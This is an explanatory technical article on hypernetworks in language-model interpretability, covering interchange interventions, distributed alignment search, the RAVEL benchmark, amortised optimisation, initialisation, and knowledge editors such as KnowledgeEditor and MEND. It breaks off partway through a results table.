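# Hypernetworks in Interpretability: Networks That Generate Weights or Interventions for Another Model

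## Background: how researchers look for a concept inside a language model

A hypernetwork is a neural network that produces the parameters of another neural network, or of a change to that network's internal state. Interpretability is the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. Interpretability researchers use hypernetworks to find where a language model represents a concept, such as a person's birth year, and to change what the model outputs about it. The network under study is called the target model, and its weights stay frozen while the hypernetwork trains.

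One such system, HyperDAS, automates an older technique, distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS looks for one concept at a time, at one place inside the model, and the researcher has to choose the place. Trying every place takes a lot of computation, which is why researchers developed HyperDAS.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, splits the name "Paris" into pieces, the last of which is "is". For each token, the model keeps a vector (a list of 4,096 numbers), and it passes these vectors through 32 layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. The running vector at a token position is called the residual stream. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced this idea, according to a course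 page of the Bau Lab at Northeastern University. The vector's value at a particular layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

Inside a layer, attention heads bring in information from other positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at a single position. Both have to write their results to the residual stream, so Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, treat it as a bottleneck and look for concepts only there. Attention in these models never draws on later positions, so information about a whole name can come together only at the name's last token or after it.

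### Swapping values between two runs

Huang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on hidden states from layer 7 of Llama2-7B. With familiar names in new sentences, the classifiers predicted nearly every attribute with an accuracy of 1.00. On unfamiliar cities, the latitude classifier had an accuracy of 0.18. Even a perfect classifier shows only that a hidden state contains the information, which the model may never use. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers intervene by changing a hidden state during a run and observing the effect on the output.

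The interchange intervention does this by altering the model's run on a base prompt, using values from its run on a counterfactual prompt. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Albert Einstein was born in" as the base and "Marie Curie was a chemist" as the counterfactual. The researcher runs the model on the Curie sentence and stores the part of the hidden state that supposedly carries the birth year. They then run the model on the Einstein sentence, overwrite the corresponding part of the hidden state with the stored values, and let the remaining layers run as usual. The Curie sentence contains no date, so any year the intervention transfers must come from what the model learned about her in training.

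In the example, the output changes from 1879 to 1934, which counts as evidence that the overwritten part carries the birth year. However, 1934 is a mistake, because it is the year Curie died. The Nobel Prize organisation's page *Marie Curie* says she was born on 7 November 1867, so a successful swap should produce 1867.

Many researchers call this operation activation patching. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the term also covers setting activations to zero or adding noise to them. An interchange intervention inserts only values that the model produces on some actual input, although the resulting mixture of old and new values may not occur on any input.

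### Features as subspaces, and distributed alignment search

Copying Curie's entire hidden state into Einstein's run would transfer her field, gender and country of birth along with her birth year. The researcher needs only the part that represents the birth year. Copying a single neuron, or entry of the vector, usually won't isolate it, because a concept is usually spread over many neurons that each help represent other concepts too.

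Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, demonstrate the difficulty with a network of two neurons. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and it should output "true" only when both are 1. With rounded numbers, it computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂  
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. The network gets all four cases right. Now take (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the counterfactual. Moving the value of x₁ from the counterfactual run into the base run ought to change the output to "true". Swapping the neuron h₁ does not achieve this: h₁ rises from −0.34 to 0.60, h₂ stays at 0.94, and the sum of 1.54 is too low. Neither neuron holds x₁ on its own. The combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ does, because the terms in x₂ cancel and x₁ is left. Swapping along that direction gives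 the neurons the values 0.60 and 1.28, whose sum of 1.88 is enough for "true".

A feature, in this sense, is a direction in the space of hidden states that carries a concept, or a subspace that several such directions span. DAS learns the directions by gradient descent. Its intervention replaces the hidden state h with

h + Rᵀ(Rĥ − Rh)

Here h is the hidden state from the base run and ĥ the one from the counterfactual run, each with d entries. R is a k × d matrix whose rows are the feature's k directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Rh gives the k coordinates of h along those directions, and Rĥ gives those of ĥ. The difference Rĥ − Rh is the change to make along the k directions, and Rᵀ, the transpose of R, turns it into a vector with d entries that can be added to h. The part of h at right angles to the k directions doesn't change. In the two-neuron network, R is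 the single row (0.94, 0.34), Rh is 0 and Rĥ is 1, so the formula adds (0.94, 0.34) to h.

The loss that DAS minimises is

L = CE( M with h ← h + Rᵀ(Rĥ − Rh), run on x̄ ; y )

where M is the target model, x̄ is the base prompt and y is the output that should follow if R has captured the concept. CE is the cross-entropy, which for a single correct token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Training adjusts R and leaves M untouched.

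The label y has to come from outside the model, because ordinary text does not record what a model should output when one fact in its hidden state is replaced with that fact's value from another prompt. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues instructed Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA model tuned to follow instructions, to output "yes" only if a price lay between two bounds. They hypothesized that the model works out an intermediate fact, whether the price exceeds the lower bound. Suppose the base prompt has bounds of 2.50 and 7.50 and a price of 1.50, and the counterfactual prompt has bounds of 3.50 and 8.50 and a price of 9.50. The correct output is "no" for both. If the intervention moves only the fact "the price exceeds the lower bound" into the base run, the output should become "yes", because the base price is already below the upper bound. Only the hypothesis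 provides this label, since neither prompt has "yes" as its correct output. The researcher therefore has to state what to look for before looking for where it is, which is why *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes such methods as "what-then-where".

Before DAS, researchers tested groups of neurons one after another. Geiger and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small network that classifies whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, both equal or both unequal. They measured the share of interventions after which the network's output matched the output predicted under the hypothesis. DAS reached 1.00 in the first layer, and the best result from searching groups of neurons was 0.60.

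### The RAVEL benchmark

A feature that changes a person's birth year may change other attributes too. Huang and colleagues built RAVEL (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models) to measure whether an intervention changes one attribute of an entity without changing the others. RAVEL covers five types of entity and 23 attributes.

| Entity type | Entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
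| City | 3,552 | country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone, continent |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
| Verb | 986 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular |
| Physical object | 563 | biological category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

Each item consists of a base prompt, a counterfactual prompt, a targeted attribute and a label. The base prompt might be "Paris is in the continent of" and the counterfactual prompt "Tokyo is a large city". If the item targets the continent, the label is "Asia", since the intervention should replace Paris's continent with Tokyo's. If it targets the language, the label for the same two prompts is "Europe", since changing the language feature should not affect the continent.

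Three scores follow from this design:

- Cause is the proportion of interventions that change the targeted attribute to the counterfactual entity's value.
- Iso is the proportion of interventions that leave an untargeted attribute at its original value, averaged over the untargeted attributes.
- Disentangle is the average of Cause and Iso.

Huang and colleagues kept only entities and prompts on which the target model is usually right, with average accuracies between 94% and 97% for Llama2-7B. They scored each method separately on entities absent from training and on prompt templates absent from training.

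An intervention that did nothing would leave almost every attribute unchanged, so its Iso score would be near 100%, its Cause score near 0 and its Disentangle score near 50%. Several methods had a lower Disentangle score. On unseen entities, swapping the whole hidden state scored 40.5%, and sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to rewrite a hidden state as a small number of active features, scored 48.6%. DAS scored 56.5% on the same test.

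Plain DAS has an obvious weakness here, because its loss rewards changing the target and ignores side effects. For the country of a city, DAS had a Cause score of 83.8% on unseen entities but an Iso score of only 30.1%. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed multi-task DAS (MDAS), which adds a penalty for disturbing other attributes:

L = L_Cause + (average of L_Iso over the other attributes)

L_Cause is the DAS loss above. L_Iso has the same form, but the base prompt asks for an untargeted attribute and the label is the base entity's own value for that attribute. When the target attribute was a city's country, MDAS raised Iso to 82.7% and lowered Cause to 65.6%. Over the whole benchmark, MDAS had the best Disentangle scores, 60.1% on unseen entities and 65.6% on unseen templates, 10 to 16 points above the score for making no intervention.

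Part of the shortfall may come from the target model. Every supervised method that Huang and colleagues tried had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude, although language could be separated from continent. Llama2-7B may not store the two attributes in each difficult pair separately, in which case no feature could score 100% on both Cause and Iso.

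Mueller and colleagues found a similar ranking on other tasks, including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. DAS did best at locating variables, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons. A linear subspace can probably be improved on, however, since *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements on the same benchmark from methods with non-linear functions.

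### The search over layers and positions

Gradient descent finds the directions in R, but only at a site the researcher has already picked, and a search at the wrong site can miss a feature completely. In the small network of Geiger and colleagues, the configuration that scored 1.00 in the first layer scored 0.57 in the second and 0.50, chance level, in the third. In Llama2-7B, the MDAS feature for a city's country already had a fairly high Cause score at layer 8, but its Iso score was 0.5 there and 0.8 at layer 16.

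The token position matters as much. Wu and colleagues found that Alpaca finishes comparing the price with its bounds around layer 10, a token or two after the price, and that the result appears at the final token of the prompt in later layers. The right position therefore depends on the layer. Because prompts differ in length and wording, researchers also need a rule that picks out a comparable place in every prompt, such as "the last token of the city's name", rather than a fixed number such as "the seventh token".

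Huang and colleagues report that DAS and MDAS took about 50 seconds per 1,000 training examples on one NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card, for a 128-dimensional subspace in Llama2-7B. At that rate, one pass over 10,000 examples would take a little over eight minutes. The table scales this time up for ten-token prompts, the 23 attributes of RAVEL and the four subspace sizes that Huang and colleagues tried, assuming every size takes equally long.

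| Search | Training runs | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, one position, one attribute | 1 | 8 minutes |
| 32 layers and 10 positions | 320 | 44 hours |
| The same for 23 attributes | 7,360 | 43 days |
| The same for 4 subspace sizes | 29,440 | 170 days |

The table also covers only interventions that read from and write to matching positions. If the two positions can differ, ten positions become a hundred pairs, and the time for a single attribute rises from 44 hours to more than 18 days.

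Huang and colleagues avoided most of this by fixing the position at the last token of the entity, which left 32 candidate sites, one for each layer. Sun and colleagues kept the same position when they used MDAS as the baseline for HyperDAS. The choice is reasonable, since the last token is the first position where the model can combine information from the whole name. But Huang and colleagues called it a simplification to get baseline results and expected the best methods to consider other tokens. Sun and colleagues add that the assumption does not hold for all entities.

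Wu and colleagues removed a different part of the search, the choice of k, the number of dimensions in the feature. For a hidden state with 1,024 entries, DAS should in principle run once for every k from 1 to 1,024. In practice researchers try a few values and may miss the right one. The method of Wu and colleagues, Boundless DAS, learns k together with the directions. It rotates the whole hidden state with a d × d matrix and gives each rotated dimension i a weight between 0 and 1:

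mᵢ = σ((i − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − i)/β)

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and b₁ and b₂ are learned boundaries. Dimensions between the boundaries take their values mostly from the counterfactual run, and those outside keep their base values. The temperature β starts high, which makes the edges gradual enough for gradient descent to shift them. It then falls during training until the weights are close to 0 or 1. For evaluation, Wu and colleagues round the weights to exactly 0 or 1.

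Alpaca was 85% accurate on the price task. The hypothesis that it checks the lower bound matched the model's output in up to 90% of interventions, and the hypothesis that it checks both bounds matched it in up to 86%. Two rival hypotheses, including one that the model measures the distance from the midpoint of the range, matched it in at most 70% and 72%. Where the method found a feature, 5% to 10% of the dimensions were enough to represent it.

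Wu and colleagues still had to search over sites. They trained at 7 of Alpaca's 32 layers, at each token position from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt, with three random seeds per experiment. Each alignment took about an hour and a half on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, and the full set of experiments used 16 of these cards for roughly two weeks. Treating several tokens as one site was impractical because the rotation matrix would be too large. For ten tokens, which together have 40,960 dimensions, it would need about 1.6 billion parameters. Stanford University's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023), a plain-language account of the work, lists this among the method's limitations, along with the need to supply the hypothesis in advance.

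Researchers were still working around the search over layers in 2026. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, used Boundless DAS to study how models choose between "he", "she" and "they". They trained it at every second layer of the smaller models. They judged this computationally infeasible for models of 32 to 72 billion parameters, so they chose the layer using a test that needs less compute, which swaps whole hidden states on 200 examples without learning a rotation. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also relies on many separate DAS interventions, and its aggregate results report the highest value across layers for each position.

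DAS also has to learn a new matrix for each concept, since the one it learns for a city's continent doesn't help find a verb's past tense. HyperDAS instead trains a single network to choose token positions and a subspace from a written description of the concept, though the researcher still picks the layer.

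## How one network is trained to produce the parameters of another

A hypernetwork H takes a description t of a task and outputs parameters θ for another network:

θ = H(t; φ)

Training adjusts the hypernetwork's own weights, φ, and the hypernetwork H computes the other network's parameters, θ, afresh from each description t. The description must be numerical, so t may be a vector that represents a task, an encoded sentence or some data. *A Brief Review of Hypernetworks in Deep Learning* (Chauhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also lists hypernetworks that take random noise as input, which researchers use to produce many versions of a network and estimate how uncertain its predictions are.

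In many hypernetworks, θ is all of the second network's weights. In interpretability, the target model's weights W stay frozen, and θ supplements them with either a change to some of the weights or the parameters of an intervention on hidden states. *SHINE* (2026), which turns a passage of text into changes to a language model's weights, divides its parameters into frozen, generated and trainable in the same way.

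In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "slow" network that produces context-dependent weight changes for a "fast" one (*Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection*, 2026). HyperNEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and colleagues published in 2009, uses evolution instead of gradient descent to train a small network that takes the coordinates of a connection in a larger network and outputs its weight. *HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016) introduced the term "hypernetwork". Its hypernetwork generates the weights of a whole layer from a vector representing that layer, and is trained together with the main network by gradient descent.

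### The gradient through a frozen model

Take one task t, with an input x and a correct output y. The loss is

L(φ) = ℓ( M(x; W, θ), y ), where θ = H(t; φ)

M is the target model and ℓ measures the error of its output, for example by cross-entropy. Since φ affects the loss only through θ, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂φ = (∂θ/∂φ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂θ

The factor ∂L/∂θ measures how much the loss changes when each generated parameter changes slightly. Backpropagation computes it by working backwards from the output of M, layer by layer, to the place where θ enters. This calculation uses the values in W, which are "frozen" in the sense that they receive no updates, although gradients still pass through the model. Each training step therefore has to run the target model forwards and backwards, which takes a lot of compute when the target is large.

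The other factor, ∂θ/∂φ, measures how each generated parameter changes with each hypernetwork weight. Backpropagation multiplies by this matrix without constructing the full matrix. The update is then φ ← φ − η ∂L/∂φ, where η is the learning rate.

This training requires θ to affect the loss smoothly. Boundless DAS does this with gradual boundaries that sharpen during training, and a hypernetwork that chooses between token positions needs a similar technique.

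A target with a single weight is enough to show an update in numbers. Let the frozen weight be w = 1 and let the target output (w + θ)x. The hypernetwork is θ = at + b, so φ consists of a and b, which start at 0.5 and 0. Task t is to multiply the input by t + 1, which means that the ideal θ equals t. For t = 2 and x = 1, the correct output is 3, and one update goes as follows:

1. The hypernetwork outputs θ = 0.5 × 2 + 0 = 1.
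2. The target outputs (1 + 1) × 1 = 2. With the loss ½(output − y)², the loss is 0.5.
3. The gradient for θ is (2 − 3) × 1 = −1.
4. Since ∂θ/∂a = t = 2 and ∂θ/∂b = 1, the gradients for a and b are −2 and −1.
5. With a learning rate of 0.1, a becomes 0.7 and b becomes 0.1.

The hypernetwork now outputs θ = 1.5 for this task, so the target outputs 2.5 and the loss falls to 0.125, while the frozen weight stays at 1.

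The same update changes the prediction for every other task. For t = 1, θ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, closer to its ideal value of 1, although training has included no example of that task. If task 1 had been to halve the input, its ideal θ would have been −0.5, and the update would have made the prediction worse. A hypernetwork can therefore help with new tasks only to the extent that their solutions vary regularly with their descriptions.

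### Imitating solutions or minimising the loss

The example trained the hypernetwork end to end, on the target's own loss. The alternative is to find a solution θ*ₜ for each training task first, by ordinary optimisation, and then train the hypernetwork to reproduce it. The two losses are

L_imitation = average over t of ‖H(t; φ) − θ*ₜ‖²

L_end-to-end = average over t, x and y of ℓ( M(x; W, H(t; φ)), y )

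In end-to-end training, the hypernetwork receives no direct supervision on the weights it produces (*A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, 2026), so any weights θ that make the target network's output correct are acceptable.

*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) compares the two signals in general terms. Imitation does not require running the target during training, and it pulls the prediction towards a known solution even where the gradient of the target's loss gives little guidance. End-to-end training can get stuck in a local optimum, but it does not require solving every training task beforehand, and it measures the target's loss directly. Two predictions at the same distance from θ*ₜ have the same imitation loss, even if one barely affects the target's output and the other ruins it.

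Imitation also has trouble when a task has several equally good solutions, as happens with the directions that DAS learns. In the two-neuron network of Geiger and colleagues, the direction (0.94, 0.34) carried the value of x₁. The direction (−0.94, −0.34) works just as well, because R appears twice in the DAS formula and the minus signs cancel. If separate DAS runs for two nearly identical descriptions ended with opposite signs, a hypernetwork that minimises the squared distance to both would be drawn towards their average, (0, 0), which changes nothing in the target. End-to-end training avoids this problem because either sign gives the same loss.

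In *Text-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025) tried both imitation and end-to-end training on a hypernetwork that reads a task description and generates a LoRA adapter, a low-rank change to a weight matrix stored as two thin matrices. Its imitations of nine existing adapters matched the originals on the corresponding tests. End-to-end training worked better on unseen tasks, with an average score of 66.3% compared with 61.8% for imitation, according to The Decoder's article *new method adapts language models without training*. Imitation seems good enough for compressing a fixed set of adapters, but weaker when the hypernetwork has to produce new ones. Researchers have also made this kind of comparison for HyperSteer, which generates vectors that steer a language model's output.

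### The size of the output

A weight matrix has far more entries than a typical network has outputs. In Llama2-7B, where a hidden state has 4,096 entries, the matrix that computes an attention layer's queries is 4,096 × 4,096 and has 16,777,216 weights. If the last hidden layer of a hypernetwork has 128 units, each connected to every output, the final layer alone needs 128 × 16,777,216 weights to generate this matrix. That is about 2.1 billion, almost a third of the size of Llama2-7B. Separate hypernetworks for the query matrices in all 32 layers would need about 69 billion weights in their final layers.

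One remedy is to share a single generator among the layers. Each layer has its own embedding, a short learned vector that the generator takes as part of its input to identify the layer. The same 2.1 billion weights are then used for all 32 layers, but the generator's final layer is no smaller than before.

Generating the matrix in chunks makes the final layer smaller. The hypernetwork runs once per chunk and takes an extra embedding that indicates which chunk to produce. Ha and colleagues used this approach for a small network that recognises handwritten digits, dividing a layer of 12,544 weights into 16 slices of 784. The hypernetwork first used 320 parameters to turn a 4-number embedding into 16 vectors of 4 numbers each. A shared final layer with 3,920 parameters then turned each vector into a slice. In total, the hypernetwork used 4,240 parameters, plus the embedding, to generate the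 layer. The digit network's accuracy was 99.24%, compared with 99.28% after ordinary training.

Sharing a hypernetwork across layers reduced accuracy more in a deeper network. When Ha and colleagues generated 36 layers of an image classifier with one hypernetwork, the number of learned parameters fell from 2.236 million to 0.148 million, but the error rate on the CIFAR-10 images rose from 5.66% to 7.23%. They attribute part of the loss to the fact that different layers need different kinds of filter, but the shared generator makes them all somewhat similar. Chauhan and colleagues note that when weights are generated in chunks, some go unused if the chunk size does not match the sizes of the layers.

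With a low-rank output, the hypernetwork generates two thin matrices instead of a full one, and their product is added to the frozen weights. For the Llama2-7B matrix and a rank of 8, the thin matrices have 4,096 × 8 entries each, or 65,536 together. *HypeLoRA* (2026) applies the method to RoBERTa, a smaller language model with a hidden size of 768. Each thin matrix has 768 × 8 = 6,144 entries, so the pair is 48 times smaller than a full 768 × 768 matrix. In one variant, the hypernetwork generates only one of the two matrices and the other stays fixed. Charakorn and colleagues found that even with low-rank outputs, most of Text-to-LoRA's parameters are in its output layer. They built versions with 55, 34 and 5 million parameters, the smallest of which generates the thin matrices one rank at a time.

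The hypernetwork can also leave the weights unchanged and output an intervention on the hidden states. Ha and colleagues came close to this with a design for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Generating a complete new matrix at every step took too much memory, so they learned one matrix and generated only a scaling factor for each of its rows. Multiplying row i of the matrix by a number multiplies entry i of the layer's result by the same number, so the generated change to the weights is equivalent to a change in the network's internal state.

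The table compares these outputs for the Llama2-7B matrix or a hidden state of the same model, again with 128 units in the last hidden layer. It leaves out bias terms and chunk embeddings.

| Output of the hypernetwork | Numbers per run | Weights in the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | 16,777,216 | 2.1 billion |
| 128-dimensional subspace of the hidden state | 524,288 | 67 million |
| Rank-8 change to the matrix | 65,536 | 8.4 million |
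| One 128 × 128 block of the matrix (1,024 runs in all) | 16,384 | 2.1 million |
| One vector to add to the hidden state | 4,096 | 0.5 million |

An intervention can require more numbers than a change to the weights. The 128-dimensional subspace, the size that Huang and colleagues used when they timed DAS, takes eight times as many numbers as the rank-8 weight change. A hypernetwork that generates subspaces may therefore also need a way to reduce how many numbers it outputs.

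### Amortised optimisation

Training a hypernetwork is a case of amortised optimisation, which means training one model to predict the solutions of many related optimisation problems. In accounting, to amortise a cost is to spread it out. For each task t, the problem is to find

θ*ₜ = the θ that minimises Lₜ(θ)

where Lₜ is the target's average loss on that task. Ordinary optimisation starts again for every t. The hypernetwork learns the mapping from t to θ*ₜ, and after training it can predict a solution in one forward pass, without computing Lₜ or its gradient.

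Once trained, a network can solve each problem much faster than optimisation can. Amos gives the example of a variational autoencoder, which compresses images into short codes. Optimising the codes for 1,024 images took 8 seconds, while a trained network predicted codes of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds. Amos says direct prediction tends to work best when a solution has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A vector added to a hidden state of Llama2-7B falls within that range, but a full weight matrix is far larger.

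A predicted solution is usually somewhat worse than an individually optimised one. The difference is the amortisation gap:

gap(t) = Lₜ(H(t; φ)) − Lₜ(θ*ₜ)

The gap in loss between the generated parameters and θ*ₜ cannot be negative if θ*ₜ is the minimum for task t. It may be positive because the hypernetwork is too small to represent the mapping, because t is unlike the training tasks, or because the description does not contain enough information to determine the solution. For Text-to-LoRA, The Decoder reports an average accuracy of 74.0% for generated adapters and 75.8% for adapters trained individually, a gap of 1.8 percentage points. Charakorn and colleagues found that performance fell when the description did not match the task.

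In practice, a hypernetwork can outperform separate optimisation runs, which may stop at a poor local solution or overfit a small training set. Amos notes that an amortised model may succeed where gradient descent on a single problem does badly, because it can use information from the other problems. A hypernetwork that outperforms separate runs of DAS has therefore not necessarily found the best possible intervention, since those runs may have been far from optimal.

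Researchers can reduce the gap by starting from the prediction and optimising further on the task, though this is slower. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* also describes semi-amortised models, which include such optimisation steps in the model and train through them. In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) propose refining the solution over successive small batches of a task's data. They argue that a model that must take in a whole dataset at once can handle only a limited amount of it. A hypernetwork whose input is a single sentence avoids this limit but has less information about the task.

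Whether the training cost is repaid depends on the number of problems. If training the hypernetwork costs C, an individual optimisation costs c and a prediction costs p, then the hypernetwork is cheaper once the number of tasks exceeds

n = C / (c − p)

Suppose that a hypernetwork takes 20 days to train and almost no time to make each prediction. If each prediction replaces a DAS search over 32 layers and 10 positions, which takes 44 hours by the earlier estimate, the hypernetwork saves time overall from the 11th concept onwards. If the researcher already knows the right site and needs only a single DAS run of a little over eight minutes, the hypernetwork takes about 3,500 concepts to break even. Imitation also requires solving the training tasks individually, so it saves time only if there are many further tasks.

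Hypernetworks are best suited to applications that repeatedly need new parameters. *vSFT* (2026), for instance, uses a generator of LoRA adapters to update an agent's weights repeatedly in response to a supervisor's verbal feedback. There is little reason to use a hypernetwork for a single task. Chauhan and colleagues advise against hypernetworks wherever a standard network would work, because the second network complicates training.

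### Initialisation and stability

Much of the difficulty in training a hypernetwork comes from the scale of the weights it generates. Before training an ordinary network, engineers set its weights to random values, scaled so that signals neither grow nor shrink as they pass through the layers. For a layer with d inputs, a standard choice is a variance of 1/d. *Principled Weight Initialization for Hypernetworks* (Chang, Flokas and Lipson, 2023) shows that this rule fails for a hypernetwork because it keeps the scale of the hypernetwork's outputs steady, and those outputs are the weights of another network.

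Suppose that a linear hypernetwork generates a linear target from an embedding with k entries of variance 1. The standard rule gives the hypernetwork's weights a variance of 1/k, and the generated weights then have a variance of 1. If the target's layers have 100 inputs, the correct variance would be 1/100. The variance of the signal grows 100-fold at every layer, and after five layers it is 10 billion times too large. Chang and colleagues correct this by giving the weights of the hypernetwork's final layer a variance of

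1 / (d · k · Var(e))

where d is the number of inputs to the target's layer and Var(e) is the variance of the embedding's entries. In their experiments, initialisation on this principle led to lower training loss and faster convergence. They argue that hypernetworks had trained successfully without it mainly because of Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients automatically. Adam cannot help if the loss overflows at the very first step, which can happen in a large enough model.

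The scale of the input also affects which learning rates work. Suppose the one-weight example starts again from a = 0.5 and b = 0 but trains on t = 10, for which the correct output is 11. The target initially outputs 6. The gradients for a and b are −50 and −5, so the same learning rate of 0.1 changes a to 5.5 and b to 0.5. The target's output rises to 56.5, and the loss rises from 12.5 to 1,035. The learning rate that worked well for t = 2 is much too high for t = 10 because the input affects both the size of θ and the size of the gradient for a.

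*Magnitude Invariant Parametrizations Improve Hypernetwork Learning* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Guttag and Dalca, 2023) shows that the generated weights are also proportional to the input in common multi-layer hypernetworks at the start of training, when the bias terms are zero, so doubling the input doubles every generated weight. In the paper's experiments, the Adam optimiser reduced the resulting instability but didn't remove its cause. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard range, removes the proportionality but can also make the generated weights independent of the input, which defeats the purpose of a hypernetwork.

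Their solution scales each input to a number γ between 0 and 1 and replaces it with the vector (cos(γπ/2), sin(γπ/2)), which always has length 1. The hypernetwork also generates a change Δθ to a separate set of learned weights θ⁰, so that θ = θ⁰ + Δθ, instead of producing all of θ. This made training faster and more stable on all the tasks they tried.

A hypernetwork that modifies a frozen language model already has the second part of this solution, because the frozen weights take the place of θ⁰. If the hypernetwork's output starts near zero, the language model initially behaves as it did before. Training can still be unstable. *HypeLoRA* generates such changes with either a multilayer perceptron or a small transformer. The perceptron's peak learning rate was 40 times lower than the transformer's because lower rates made its training more stable.

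## Hypernetworks that generate weights: knowledge editors, adapters and small readable networks

Hypernetworks that change the weights of a frozen language model are mainly used as knowledge editors, which correct single facts, and as adapter generators, which prepare the model for a task or give it the contents of a document. Both matter for interpretability because a weight change that alters only one behaviour might show where the model stores the knowledge behind it.

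### Editing a single fact

Fine-tuning a model on one corrected answer usually fixes that answer but damages others. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, trained a hypernetwork called KnowledgeEditor to predict a better weight change. In one of their examples, a question-answering model gives "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, and the editor has to change the answer to "Windhoek". For each weight matrix W, it works as follows:

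1. A recurrent network reads the question, the current answer and the desired answer, and condenses them into one vector.
2. Backpropagation through the target model gives G, the gradient of the loss on the desired answer with respect to W.
3. Small networks turn the vector from step 1 into four more vectors and a number η.
4. Two of the four vectors form a matrix A and the other two form a matrix B. Each entry of A or B is the product of one entry from each of its two vectors.
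5. The weight change is ΔW = σ(η) · (A ⊙ G + B), where ⊙ multiplies matching entries.

A rescales each entry of the gradient, and B adds a change that does not depend on the gradient. The factor σ(η) lies between 0 and 1, so the hypernetwork can leave a matrix almost unchanged by setting the factor near 0. For a 768 × 768 matrix, the hypernetwork outputs 3,073 numbers instead of 589,824, and the gradient provides the rest of the detail. A version without the gradient learned far too slowly.

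Training minimises the loss on the new answer a, for the question and its paraphrases, under a limit on how much other predictions change:

minimise Σ L(θ + Δθ; x̂, a) over paraphrases x̂

subject to Σ KL( p(· | x′; θ) ‖ p(· | x′; θ + Δθ) ) ≤ m over other inputs x′

Here θ stands for the target's original weights. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 if they are identical. Whenever more than 90% of edits succeed, the training procedure multiplies the limit m by 0.8, down to a chosen minimum.

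The table gives results for BART, a language model with 139 million parameters, on question answering.

| Method | New answer given | Other answers kept | New answer given to paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100.0% | 67.6% | 97.8% |
| Fine-tuning, first layer only | 98.7% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 94.7% | 98.7% | 86.5% |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained with paraphrases | 94.1% | 98.6% | 91.2% |
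| Same hypernetwork, limiting the size of the weight change instead | 99.1% | 46.7% | 97.2% |

The limit applies to predictions because, as the last row shows, a small change in the weights can still change a large share of the model's answers.

### Why a gradient is cheap to edit

KnowledgeEditor did not work on larger models. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested it on four models with 2.7 to 11 billion parameters, and at most 4% of its edits succeeded. The paper's own editor, MEND, takes the gradient as input and outputs an improved version of it.

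Feeding the full gradient into a simple hypernetwork would require an impractical number of weights. For a 4,096 × 4,096 query matrix in Llama2-7B, a single linear layer that turned the gradient into just two vectors of 4,096 numbers would need 4,096² × 8,192 weights, or about 137 billion.

MEND avoids this because of the way gradients arise. Suppose a layer multiplies its input u by W to get z = Wu, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to z. Each weight Wᵢⱼ affects the loss only by multiplying uⱼ and adding the result to zᵢ, so

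∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢuⱼ, or for the whole matrix, ∂L/∂W = δuᵀ

If u = (1, 2) and δ = (3, −1), the rows of the gradient are (3, 6) and (−1, −2), both multiples of u. A matrix with this property has rank one. The 16.8 million entries of the gradient for the query matrix can therefore be computed from two vectors with 8,192 entries in total. A linear layer from 8,192 numbers to 8,192 numbers has 67 million weights, and MEND reduces this further with low-rank matrices. When the text has several tokens, the gradient is the sum of one rank-one matrix per token. MEND transforms each token's pair of vectors separately and adds up the results.

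From u and δ, MEND computes new vectors ũ and δ̃, and the edited matrix is W − αδ̃ũᵀ, where α is a learned step size. For any later input v, the layer then outputs

Wv − α(ũ · v)δ̃

The edit shifts the layer's output along δ̃ for every input that is not orthogonal to ũ, and has no effect on the rest. To generalise well, the editor has to find a ũ that is orthogonal to the layer's inputs for unrelated questions but not to its inputs for paraphrases of the edited question.

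The training loss is 0.1 · L_edit + L_loc, where L_edit is the loss on a rephrased version of the edited question and L_loc is the KL divergence between the original and edited models on an unrelated input. MEND's initial weights make it output its input unchanged, so training starts from ordinary gradient steps. With a standard random initialisation instead, edit success on a small text generator fell from 86% to 27%.

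Mitchell and colleagues define edit success as accuracy on the edited input and its rephrasings together.

| Target model | Fine-tuning | KnowledgeEditor | MEND |
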